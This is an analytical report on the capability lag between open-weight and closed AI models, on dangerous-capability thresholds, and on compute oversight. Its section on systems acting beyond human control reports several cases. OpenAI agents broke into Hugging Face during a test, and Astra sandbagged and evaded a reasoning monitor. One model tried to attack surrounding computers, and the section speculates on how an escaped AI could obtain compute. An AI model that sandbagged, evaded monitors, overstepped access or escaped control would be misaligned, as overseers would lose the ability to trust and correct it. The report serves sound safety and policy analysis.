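Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In October 2025, Epoch AI used it to compare open and closed models released since January 2023. For each score that an open model had reached, Epoch measured how much earlier a closed model had reached it. On average, open models trailed by 3.5 months (with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months) and by 7 points. At times there was no gap; for example, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

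Epoch AI estimated the lag again for 1 January to 28 May 2026, using a different method. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was 4 months and the average gap 8 points. The increase from 3.5 to 4 months is well within the earlier margin of error. The two figures also aren't quite comparable, because the first is an average over capability levels and the second over days.

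The 2026 figures look inconsistent with each other. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points ought to mean:

8 / 14 x 12 = 6.9 months

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, so a model that is probably a little worse can still pass. If Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would be 6 months.

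The rest of the difference comes from the frontier moving faster than usual. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best score rose by 11.7 points, or about 16.5 points a year. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes 5.8 months.

Six months is therefore the better estimate of how long an open model takes to match a closed one. Someone preparing defences might still plan on four months, since the open model may already be as good by then.

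The table applies the stricter test to some leading open models. The lags are calculated by simple arithmetic from the scores Epoch published for 1 September 2026.

| Open model | Released | Score | First closed model to score higher | Lag at release (months) | Points behind the best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
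| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The lag is shortest on the day a leading open model comes out, then grows by a day each day until the next one. By 15 July 2026, GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was almost eight months behind. The next day another Chinese company, Moonshot, launched Kimi K3 and cut the lag to 4.4 months. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, which would add eleven days if the lag is counted from then. The 4.4-month figure is rough, because Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of three to seven months.

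### The same models on different tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures the lag on cyber attacks alone. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

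On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier even at release. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the gap may be slightly smaller than it appears.

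AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models for the US government. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports a much shorter lag. It matches each leading open model to the earliest closed model with the same score on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

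| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro: lag in months | GLM-5.2: lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network attack | More than 7 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, overall capability | 8 | 6 |
| Epoch AI's index, stricter test | 8.5 | 6.9 |

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the longest lag is almost four times the shortest, although every row uses the same model and release date. The choice of test changes the estimated lag by far more than the half-month difference between Epoch's two averages.

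Some of this variation may come from developers training their models to do well on well-known benchmarks. A comparison of 17 benchmarks, with about 110 data points, separated public tests from private ones, whose questions developers couldn't practise on. For each test, it measured how long after closed models open models reached successive score levels, usually five percentage points apart. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

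Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to public ones. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese developers are slightly more focused on benchmarks than their US rivals, but he thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to this alone.

Another possible explanation for the gap on private tests is that the tests were run badly. Testers don't want to send secret questions to a model's developer, so they often run open models through other hosting companies that promise to keep no data. A fault in a host's software can make a model perform worse than it should, and small losses are hard to notice. Such faults would exaggerate the gap mainly on private tests. Closed models may also have had some advantage on two private tests, because OpenAI had access to part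 of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark and the ARC puzzles have passed through closed developers' systems.

The company blog Gradient reports that Kimi K3 came third on the Vals Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The index uses unpublished tasks from fields such as law and finance and runs every model in the same way. Benchmark tuning is probably real, but given this result on private tasks, doubling every public figure to allow for tuning would be too crude.

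Kimi K3 was much further behind on cyber attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models. TechInformed reported that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. A model can therefore trail by about four months on a general index and by longer on a particular dangerous skill.

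### Models that fit one graphics card

Most of these open models are too large to run on a gaming PC. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even compressed to about 4 bits each, they would need about 1.5 terabytes, or the memory of eleven H200 chips. The largest model that fits comfortably on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, is about a seventieth of Kimi K3's size.

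In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag for models that fit on a consumer GPU. It set a limit of 28 billion parameters for the older RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 5090, then collected scores for the best open models below those limits. It drew one line through these scores over time and another through the scores of frontier models, and measured the average distance between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag (months) |
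|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 |

Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. Consistent with this, the longest lag is on LM Arena, where people choose the questions. The size limits also assume that the model works on no more than about 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens in one answer, and Epoch expects those to take up about 15 of the card's 32 gigabytes. By Epoch's formula, that would leave room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters.

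The data for this estimate end in August 2025, but Epoch's newer index scores allow a rough update. Alibaba, a Chinese company, makes a model within the 5090's limit, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which scored 145.0 in April 2026. The first closed model to beat that score was o3, released almost exactly a year earlier. The index covers few small models, so it may omit a better one.

It is hard to tell from this whether the graphics-card lag has grown. The same calculation for OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, gives a lag of about eight months. If its score had been just 0.2 points lower, the lag would have been almost eleven months.

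### The lag behind unreleased models

Developers usually have a model for some time before they sell access to it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume for the sake of argument that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5. An open model that matched Fable 5 six months after its release would then lag by almost ten months, measured from the end of training.

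If a developer keeps its best model private, the measured lag can shrink without any open model improving, because open models are then compared with a weaker closed model. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its figure may understate the true gap. The scores Epoch published for September, for example, don't include Mythos Preview, which was withheld.

### Whether the lag is growing

AISI's figures suggest that the lag has shrunk. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag fell from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. But the comparison of public and private benchmarks found that the lag on both was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

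Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Open models looked weak in December 2024, when the best was DeepSeek-V3. A few weeks later DeepSeek released R1, which was only about a month behind on Epoch's index. Analysts are therefore likely to see the gap closing if they start with V3 and widening if they start with R1. On Epoch's index, the lag grew during 2025 and has since moved between about four and eight months with no clear direction.

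Cloutier and colleagues see a more regular pattern and conclude that the time open models need to match closed ones halves with each era of language models. They define three eras, each beginning when a closed developer makes an important advance, and choose different benchmarks for each. In the second era, open models took 8.5 months to match the first leading closed model, OpenAI's o1-preview. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

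Three eras are very few data points, and the first is doubtful. In their data, open models didn't match GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1-405B came out in July 2024, but on Epoch's index, Llama 2-70B had matched the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo a year earlier. Their measure also stops once an open model matches the *first* closed model of an era, and by then the leading labs have usually released better models. The researchers still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their benchmarks.

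The evidence doesn't support a confident forecast of whether the lag will grow or shrink. For 2026 up to August, a reasonable estimate is that trailing models were four to eight months behind on general tests, and probably further behind on some dangerous skills.

### Why the measured lag is months rather than years

The measured lags are far shorter than the times the catching-up formula gives for followers who train their own models without help.

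| Follower | Training a model without help | Downloading released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Company with a hundredth of the leader's budget | 1.4 to 3.3 years | About 4 to 8 months |
| Person with a hundred-thousandth | 3.4 to 8.3 years | About 6 to 12 months |

Capability spreads quickly today, probably because a few well-funded developers give their model weights away. If they stopped, most people would have to wait years instead of months for new capabilities.

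The evidence supports part of this. The leading open models of 2026 came from a few large companies, including Z.ai, which CAISI reports had a market value of $65 billion in July 2026. Other open developers would not have replaced these companies immediately. Google's Gemma 4, among the stronger open models from outside China that spring, scored 142.4 in April 2026, more than 15 months behind the frontier. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out the same month. But Gemma 4 is a small model, so its score is weak evidence of what Google could have released.

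The inference is weaker if "well-funded" means owning an enormous cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 x 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5. At 40 per cent of full speed, that is about 1,900 H100s for 90 days, drawing less than three megawatts. Six and a half months earlier, xAI had used perhaps 86 times as much compute for Grok 4, which scored slightly lower. With efficiency growing between four and ten times a year, Moonshot would have needed two to three years, by the formula, to make up that difference in compute.

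Epoch labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used its compute badly. The estimate for Kimi K2.5 also leaves out failed experiments and any larger model whose outputs Moonshot may have learned from. Even so, a skilled company can evidently get close to the frontier within months by retraining. Most people are probably held back more by a lack of staff, data and money for experiments than by a lack of chips for one final run. Fast spread depends on a few capable developers choosing to publish, but they don't need frontier-sized clusters.

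### What could change the lag

If every developer stopped releasing weights, the lag would grow by one month each month, because downloaded copies would stay in use but wouldn't improve. If Kimi K3 had been the last open model, the lag on Epoch's index would have reached nine months in December 2026. It would keep growing until somebody outside the leading companies trained and published a better model.

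Chinese companies seem more likely to withhold some of their best models than to stop releasing weights altogether. Alibaba already withholds some, and Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's own service. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai did the same, Chinese companies would still be close behind the frontier, but anyone who wanted their own copy of a model would have to use an older or smaller one. Most of that effect would disappear if even one company released the weights of its best model. The release of Kimi K3, for example, cut the lag by three and a half months in a day.

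Withholding the strongest closed models could also slow followers down by leaving them with nothing to distil. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker on cyber attacks than on general benchmarks. For example, the teacher model might refuse to answer questions about hacking, so the student learns little about it. If that is right, limits on what outsiders can ask a frontier model might lengthen the lag on the most dangerous skills even if the general lag stayed the same. The evidence is thin, however. Moonshot may just have put less effort into cyber tasks, and open models hadn't had much time to match the large jump in cyber capability that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

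Restricting a model's release doesn't stop rivals from finding the same methods themselves. Cloutier and colleagues expect other developers to work out each advance eventually, with or without distillation. A developer that withholds a model therefore gains time, and it gains more when the advance is harder to rediscover.

Hardware prices mainly affect the graphics-card lag. The move from the 4090 to the 5090 added 8 gigabytes of memory and raised Epoch's limit on model size from about 27 billion to 40 billion parameters. Cheaper memory would let people run larger and more recent models at home, while a shortage would keep them on smaller ones. People willing to use a hosting company can avoid this limit. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed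 models it tested against.

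## Which dangerous capabilities need the frontier

A lag of several months matters a great deal for some dangers and hardly at all for others. Some harms depend on absolute capability, or what a model can do regardless of how it compares with others. A trailing model can cause these harms once it reaches the necessary level, even if the frontier has moved on. When harm instead depends on capability relative to what rivals and defenders have, the same model may arrive too late to do much damage.

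Some dangerous capabilities require a large training run, some require thousands of chips to run a finished model, and some require neither. Rules on rented computing power can help only where an attacker is likely to rent enough of it to be noticed.

### Cyber attack

AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers on four connected subnetworks. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking complete control.

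Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10, up from the 2 of 10 in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

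With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so some of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

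OpenAI makes a stronger claim about GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and on 1 September it designated Astra its first model at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

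Much of the evidence comes from expert-led tests. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary account full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on testing done with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

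Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

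### Whether old attack skills stay dangerous

A cyber capability may become less dangerous once defenders have had it for a while, because they can use it to remove flaws that attackers would otherwise find later. AISI tried this on a test version of its own research platform. In two weeks, staff working with a range of frontier models found and fixed several real problems, including an unnoticed error that let attackers impersonate other users.

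OpenAI's release plan depends on a head start of this kind. It first gave Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). In its cybersecurity plan, the company says that frontier cyber capability is unlikely to remain concentrated, so it doesn't expect to keep attackers out indefinitely.

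The counterargument is that many organisations don't fix known flaws, as the slow pace of repairs after Mythos Preview suggests. Publishing a repair can even help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of open-source code to see what was wrong. ExploitBench gives a model similar information: the vulnerable code, a short description of the flaw and the change that fixed it. A trailing model that can turn a published repair into an attack threatens everyone who hasn't installed the repair, even if defenders found the flaw first with a better model.

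Both arguments seem right, for different targets. A bank with a large security team can use a six-month lead over attackers, so the danger it faces depends mostly on whether their models are better than its own. For an organisation that rarely updates its software, the danger depends on the absolute capability of the attackers' models, because a model that could break in last year can probably still break in today.

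Attackers can run released weights without a commercial provider, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out. Some may still rent a server for convenience or to hide their location, but a cloud company is unlikely to notice one server.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The biological danger from a model depends mostly on its absolute capability. Giving defenders a better model does not make a known pathogen harmless, and governments can't protect people as quickly as a company can update its software.

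Written tests suggest that leading models outperform many experts on parts of this work. Astra correctly answered about 56 per cent of a set of difficult virology questions, while human virologists averaged 22 per cent. But making a weapon also takes laboratory work, in which people can contaminate a sample or misjudge whether cells look healthy. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the physical work.

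They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, including YouTube, but only one could use language models. These were the leading models available in mid-2025, with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

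The main measure was completing three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial couldn't measure the effect precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval puts the success rate with AI between about a quarter of the rate without it and 2.6 times that rate. By a rough calculation, the trial would probably have failed to detect even a doubling of the success rate.

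The partial results were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

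These results are good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. They are weaker evidence about newer models, especially since some of the difficulty came from model mistakes that a better one might avoid. A malicious group could also have more time, more money or a member with some training.

### What the developers' thresholds mean

Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model has what Anthropic calls CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and to use them. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that a model now meets Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, only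 if it can replace world-leading specialists through the whole process of developing one.

| Developer | Help with known weapons | Help with novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: treats Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having it | CB-2: judges that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 do not have it |
| OpenAI | High: treats GPT-6 Astra as having reached it | Critical: judges that GPT-6 Astra has not reached it |

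Anthropic applies its CB-1 classification to Opus 5 and the matching protections to Sonnet 5.5, but that doesn't mean it has seen novices make weapons with either model. OpenAI likewise describes its High classification as a precaution and says that further laboratory studies could change it. Astra passed three of the four tests OpenAI uses for this level, though it passed one of them only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. It fell short of strong human experts on the fourth, which requires finding errors in published laboratory procedures.

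The judgements about novel weapons are also uncertain. Anthropic found this harder to judge for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, points to Anthropic's dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human work. In OpenAI's new tests, Astra has to predict the results of unpublished experiments, such as which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells. Astra scored 0.45 on the coronavirus test, well below OpenAI's warning level of 0.75. But OpenAI set that level partly by surveying 14 experts, and describes it as preliminary.

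### Why specialised biological models need less computing power

A general model has to learn languages, programming, history and much else before it can discuss a virus. A specialised biological model learns only patterns in biological data, such as how a protein's sequence affects its shape. It can be much smaller and needs less training data. A standard approximation shows how much this saves:

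training operations = 6 x parameters x pieces of training data

Training a hypothetical model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, would take about 9 x 10^21 operations, less than a two-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4. At the efficiency assumed for the training runs discussed earlier, 33 H100s could do this in about eight days.

This is why the 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, was a thousandth of its general threshold. A threshold high enough to exclude ordinary chatbots would also have excluded almost every biological model. Even the lower threshold would have excluded the hypothetical model above, and lowering it further would have covered a larger amount of harmless medical research.

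Specialised tools can also beat much larger general models at the task the tools were built for. OpenAI asked Astra to design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to, and its designs beat those from Ledidi, a freely available design program, 11 per cent of the time. This is only modest evidence that Ledidi's designs would work better in practice, because another computer model judged the designs and nobody checked them in a laboratory. OpenAI has retired the test, partly for that reason.

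General models might still make specialised ones easier to use or copy. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested whether AI agents could rebuild biological models from published papers. A version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone without the skill to build a specialised model might therefore get help from a frontier model, then train the specialised one on a few dozen chips. The frontier developer could notice the request, but a cloud company renting out the chips probably wouldn't recognise the danger.

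### Whether safeguards survive in open models

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that a developer can't enforce any guardrail once people have downloaded a model's weights. The model may still refuse dangerous requests because of its training, but AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse this easily. AISI met hardly any resistance in its cyber tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by retrying a few times.

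When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it relied on the model's limited capability for safety, rather than on its refusals surviving. The model had stayed below the High threshold even after retraining. This protection disappears as open models improve. If an open model reached the level at which Anthropic applies its CB-1 protections, people could run it without those protections.

### A rival state's military and strategic use

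States compete with each other, so they care mostly about relative capability. An intelligence service gains less from a model that finds flaws in foreign networks if the other side has already used a better model to fix them. Weapons of mass destruction are one exception, because a state may need only enough help to complete a weapon. BIS lists these weapons among its reasons for the November 2026 rule.

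States also care about total computing capacity. A criminal may need only one successful attack, but a state might want to probe thousands of networks at once, translate and summarise everything it intercepts, and test many weapon designs in simulation. Each of these jobs takes additional computing power. A state that downloads an open model gets the same skills as any other user, but how much work it can do with the model depends on how many chips it controls.

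Rules on large rentals therefore fit this risk better than they fit the other risks. Harm grows with the amount of computing power used, and Chinese companies that can't buy advanced US chips have an obvious reason to rent them. These customers are often large companies with known headquarters, so a data centre can identify them more easily than a lone attacker. The rules are aimed at both training and running models, so they would remain useful even if China no longer needed foreign chips to train a competitive model.

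The rule can't limit everything a state might do. China has its own chips and data centres, and its government could reserve them for military work, leaving less for civilian companies. The rule might then slow Chinese businesses before it slowed the Chinese army. A state may also hold secrets that improve a modest model, such as classified weapons data or undisclosed software flaws. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, call this kind of improvement "asset gain". They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would, though they consider the size of the effect in secret government work very hard to estimate.

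State attackers do not always need many chips either. Goemans and colleagues describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system for cyber attacks around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025. The group used a model that an American company was already running, so limiting large chip rentals by Chinese companies would probably not have stopped it. Anthropic was better placed than any chip seller to see what the group was doing.

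### Systems acting beyond human control

An AI system might also cause harm without anyone asking it to, by pursuing a goal in ways its developers didn't intend and can't stop. To do this on a large scale, it would probably have to plan over long periods, get past security measures and avoid being noticed. These abilities tend to improve as models become more capable in general, so the first system with enough of them is likely to appear at the frontier. This might happen months before release, while the developer is still training or testing the system.

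A milder incident of this kind has already happened. OpenAI's agents were taking a cyber test called ExploitGym when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Know-your-customer rules would have helped little, because OpenAI's identity was already known. A government worried about such incidents would need to know what developers are doing inside their own clusters, which is closer to the purpose of the revoked reporting rules.

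Some of Astra's test results support the view that new abilities of this kind appear first in leading models. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test and to hide this from a monitor that read only its written reasoning. The monitor caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's cases, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI also found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not directly test whether it could do so.

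But a system must be inclined to misbehave as well as able to, and a more capable model isn't necessarily more inclined. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding computers instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none, although Astra is the more capable model. OpenAI cautions that a model that shows no failures in such tests may still be unreliable, partly because it may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic has also become less certain about the risk from its own models since similar incidents came to light.

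If good training can reduce a system's inclination to do harm, the first system to do serious harm might come from a less careful developer a few months behind the leader. That would weaken the case for watching only the frontier but not remove it, because the follower's model would still need abilities that the leader's model probably had first. Governments could learn from tests at the leading companies that such abilities had arrived, but not who would misuse or mishandle them.

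The problem would spread if the model were copied. OpenAI runs Astra with a system that can automatically stop tasks when it detects unauthorised behaviour. People who download or steal a model's weights can run it without such a system, and each may change how it behaves.

Barnett also includes models that can speed up AI research, because they might produce a dangerous successor even if they aren't dangerous themselves. Copies of such a model could find better training methods without a large training run of their own. Neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-6 Astra has reached its developer's threshold for automating AI research, according to the developers' own assessments.

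A system that escaped would need computers to run on. If it tried to rent them, identity checks might expose it, because cloud companies expect a real person or business behind each account. But it might get a human to rent them, or use other people's computers if it were good at breaking into networks. This remains speculative, because OpenAI's test measured whether models tried to break in, not whether they could then keep themselves running.

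### How inference scaling cuts both ways

Developers can improve a model's results without retraining it through inference scaling, which means using more computing power on each problem. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and combine the best parts. This helps trailing models in some cases. Goemans and colleagues report that one such method let Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough for an ordinary gaming card, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

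A threshold based on training operations doesn't count any of this extra work. A model that looked safe in its developer's tests may also do better for an attacker who lets it run longer. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have got further with more.

But extra inference doesn't always let a weaker model catch up. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so the leaders may gain more than the followers. Extra inference also doesn't help much if a model can't solve the next step at all. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled.

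Large amounts of inference also need a lot of hardware. The number of operations is roughly:

operations = 2 x parameters used per token x tokens

Large models often use only part of their network at a time. If a model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, an attack attempt of 100 million tokens takes 8 x 10^18 operations. Running a model usually uses less of a chip's capacity than training does, so this estimate assumes 10 per cent of full speed. One attempt then takes a single H100 about 22 hours, or a server with eight of them about three hours.

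That server would need almost four months to make a thousand attempts. A customer with 758 H100s, just over the November limit, could make them in about 30 hours. A million attempts would take the same customer more than three years, but a site the size of Stargate Abilene could finish them in about a day. These figures exclude delays between steps and would change with a different model, but the proportions would stay the same.

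One graphics card is therefore enough for someone who needs one copy of a small model, while a large operation may still need a data centre. Barnett argues that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses thousands of chips for inference, people may be able to run it that way only on large clusters that governments already monitor. But if a few chips are enough, the weights are the main thing to control.

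The table brings these differences together. Its entries are judgements from the evidence above, and better methods or cheaper chips could change them.

| Risk | Absolute or relative capability? | Does it need a large training run? | How much inference does it need? | Is rented cloud capacity the likely source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Absolute against neglected systems; mostly relative against well-defended ones | Yes to create the model; no to use released weights | One server for a single attack; hundreds of chips or more for a mass campaign | Possibly, but usually in amounts too small to stand out |
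| Biological or chemical weapons | Mostly absolute | Yes for general assistants; no for specialised biological models | Little | Not necessarily; a small rental or a private machine may be enough |
| A rival state's military and strategic use | Mostly relative, along with total capacity | Yes, to compete at the frontier | A great deal | Yes for companies that can't buy advanced chips, alongside the state's own data centres |
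| Systems acting beyond human control | Absolute for the ability to act alone; relative to the people and systems trying to stop it | Probably, for the first such system | One server may run a copy; many copies need far more | At first, more likely the developer's own cluster; later copies could run anywhere |

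## What seeing a data centre reveals about its users

To enforce a rule against a rival state's use of rented chips, a government has to know that a data centre exists, who is using it and what they are running there. Evidence of one of these often reveals little about the others.

The concentration of frontier computing helps most with finding data centres, because satellites and permit offices can identify a site that draws hundreds of megawatts. It helps somewhat with identifying who uses them, because few companies can pay for such a site and they usually announce it, although a public cloud site may have thousands of customers. It helps least with determining what those users are running, because a site's size only limits how large a job could be. To learn more, a government needs help from whoever operates the chips.

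### What a cloud provider can see

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six commercial providers and read companies' privacy policies to find out what those companies already record.

| Kind of information | Examples | Does the provider normally have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes, though much of it comes from the customer |
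| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter them |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes |
| Readings from each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do |
| The work itself | Code, training data, model settings | No |

A provider can use its billing records to put a limit on the size of a customer's training run. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days:

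1. 10,000 chips x 60 days x 24 hours = 14.4 million chip-hours.
2. At 40 per cent of full speed, an H100 performs about 1.42 x 10^18 16-bit operations an hour.
3. The customer can therefore perform about 2 x 10^25 operations.

That is twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's. The provider knows that the customer could have trained a model covered by the EU law, but almost certainly couldn't have reached California's threshold on these chips alone. The bill doesn't show whether the customer trained one large model, trained fifty small ones or spent the two months running a chatbot.

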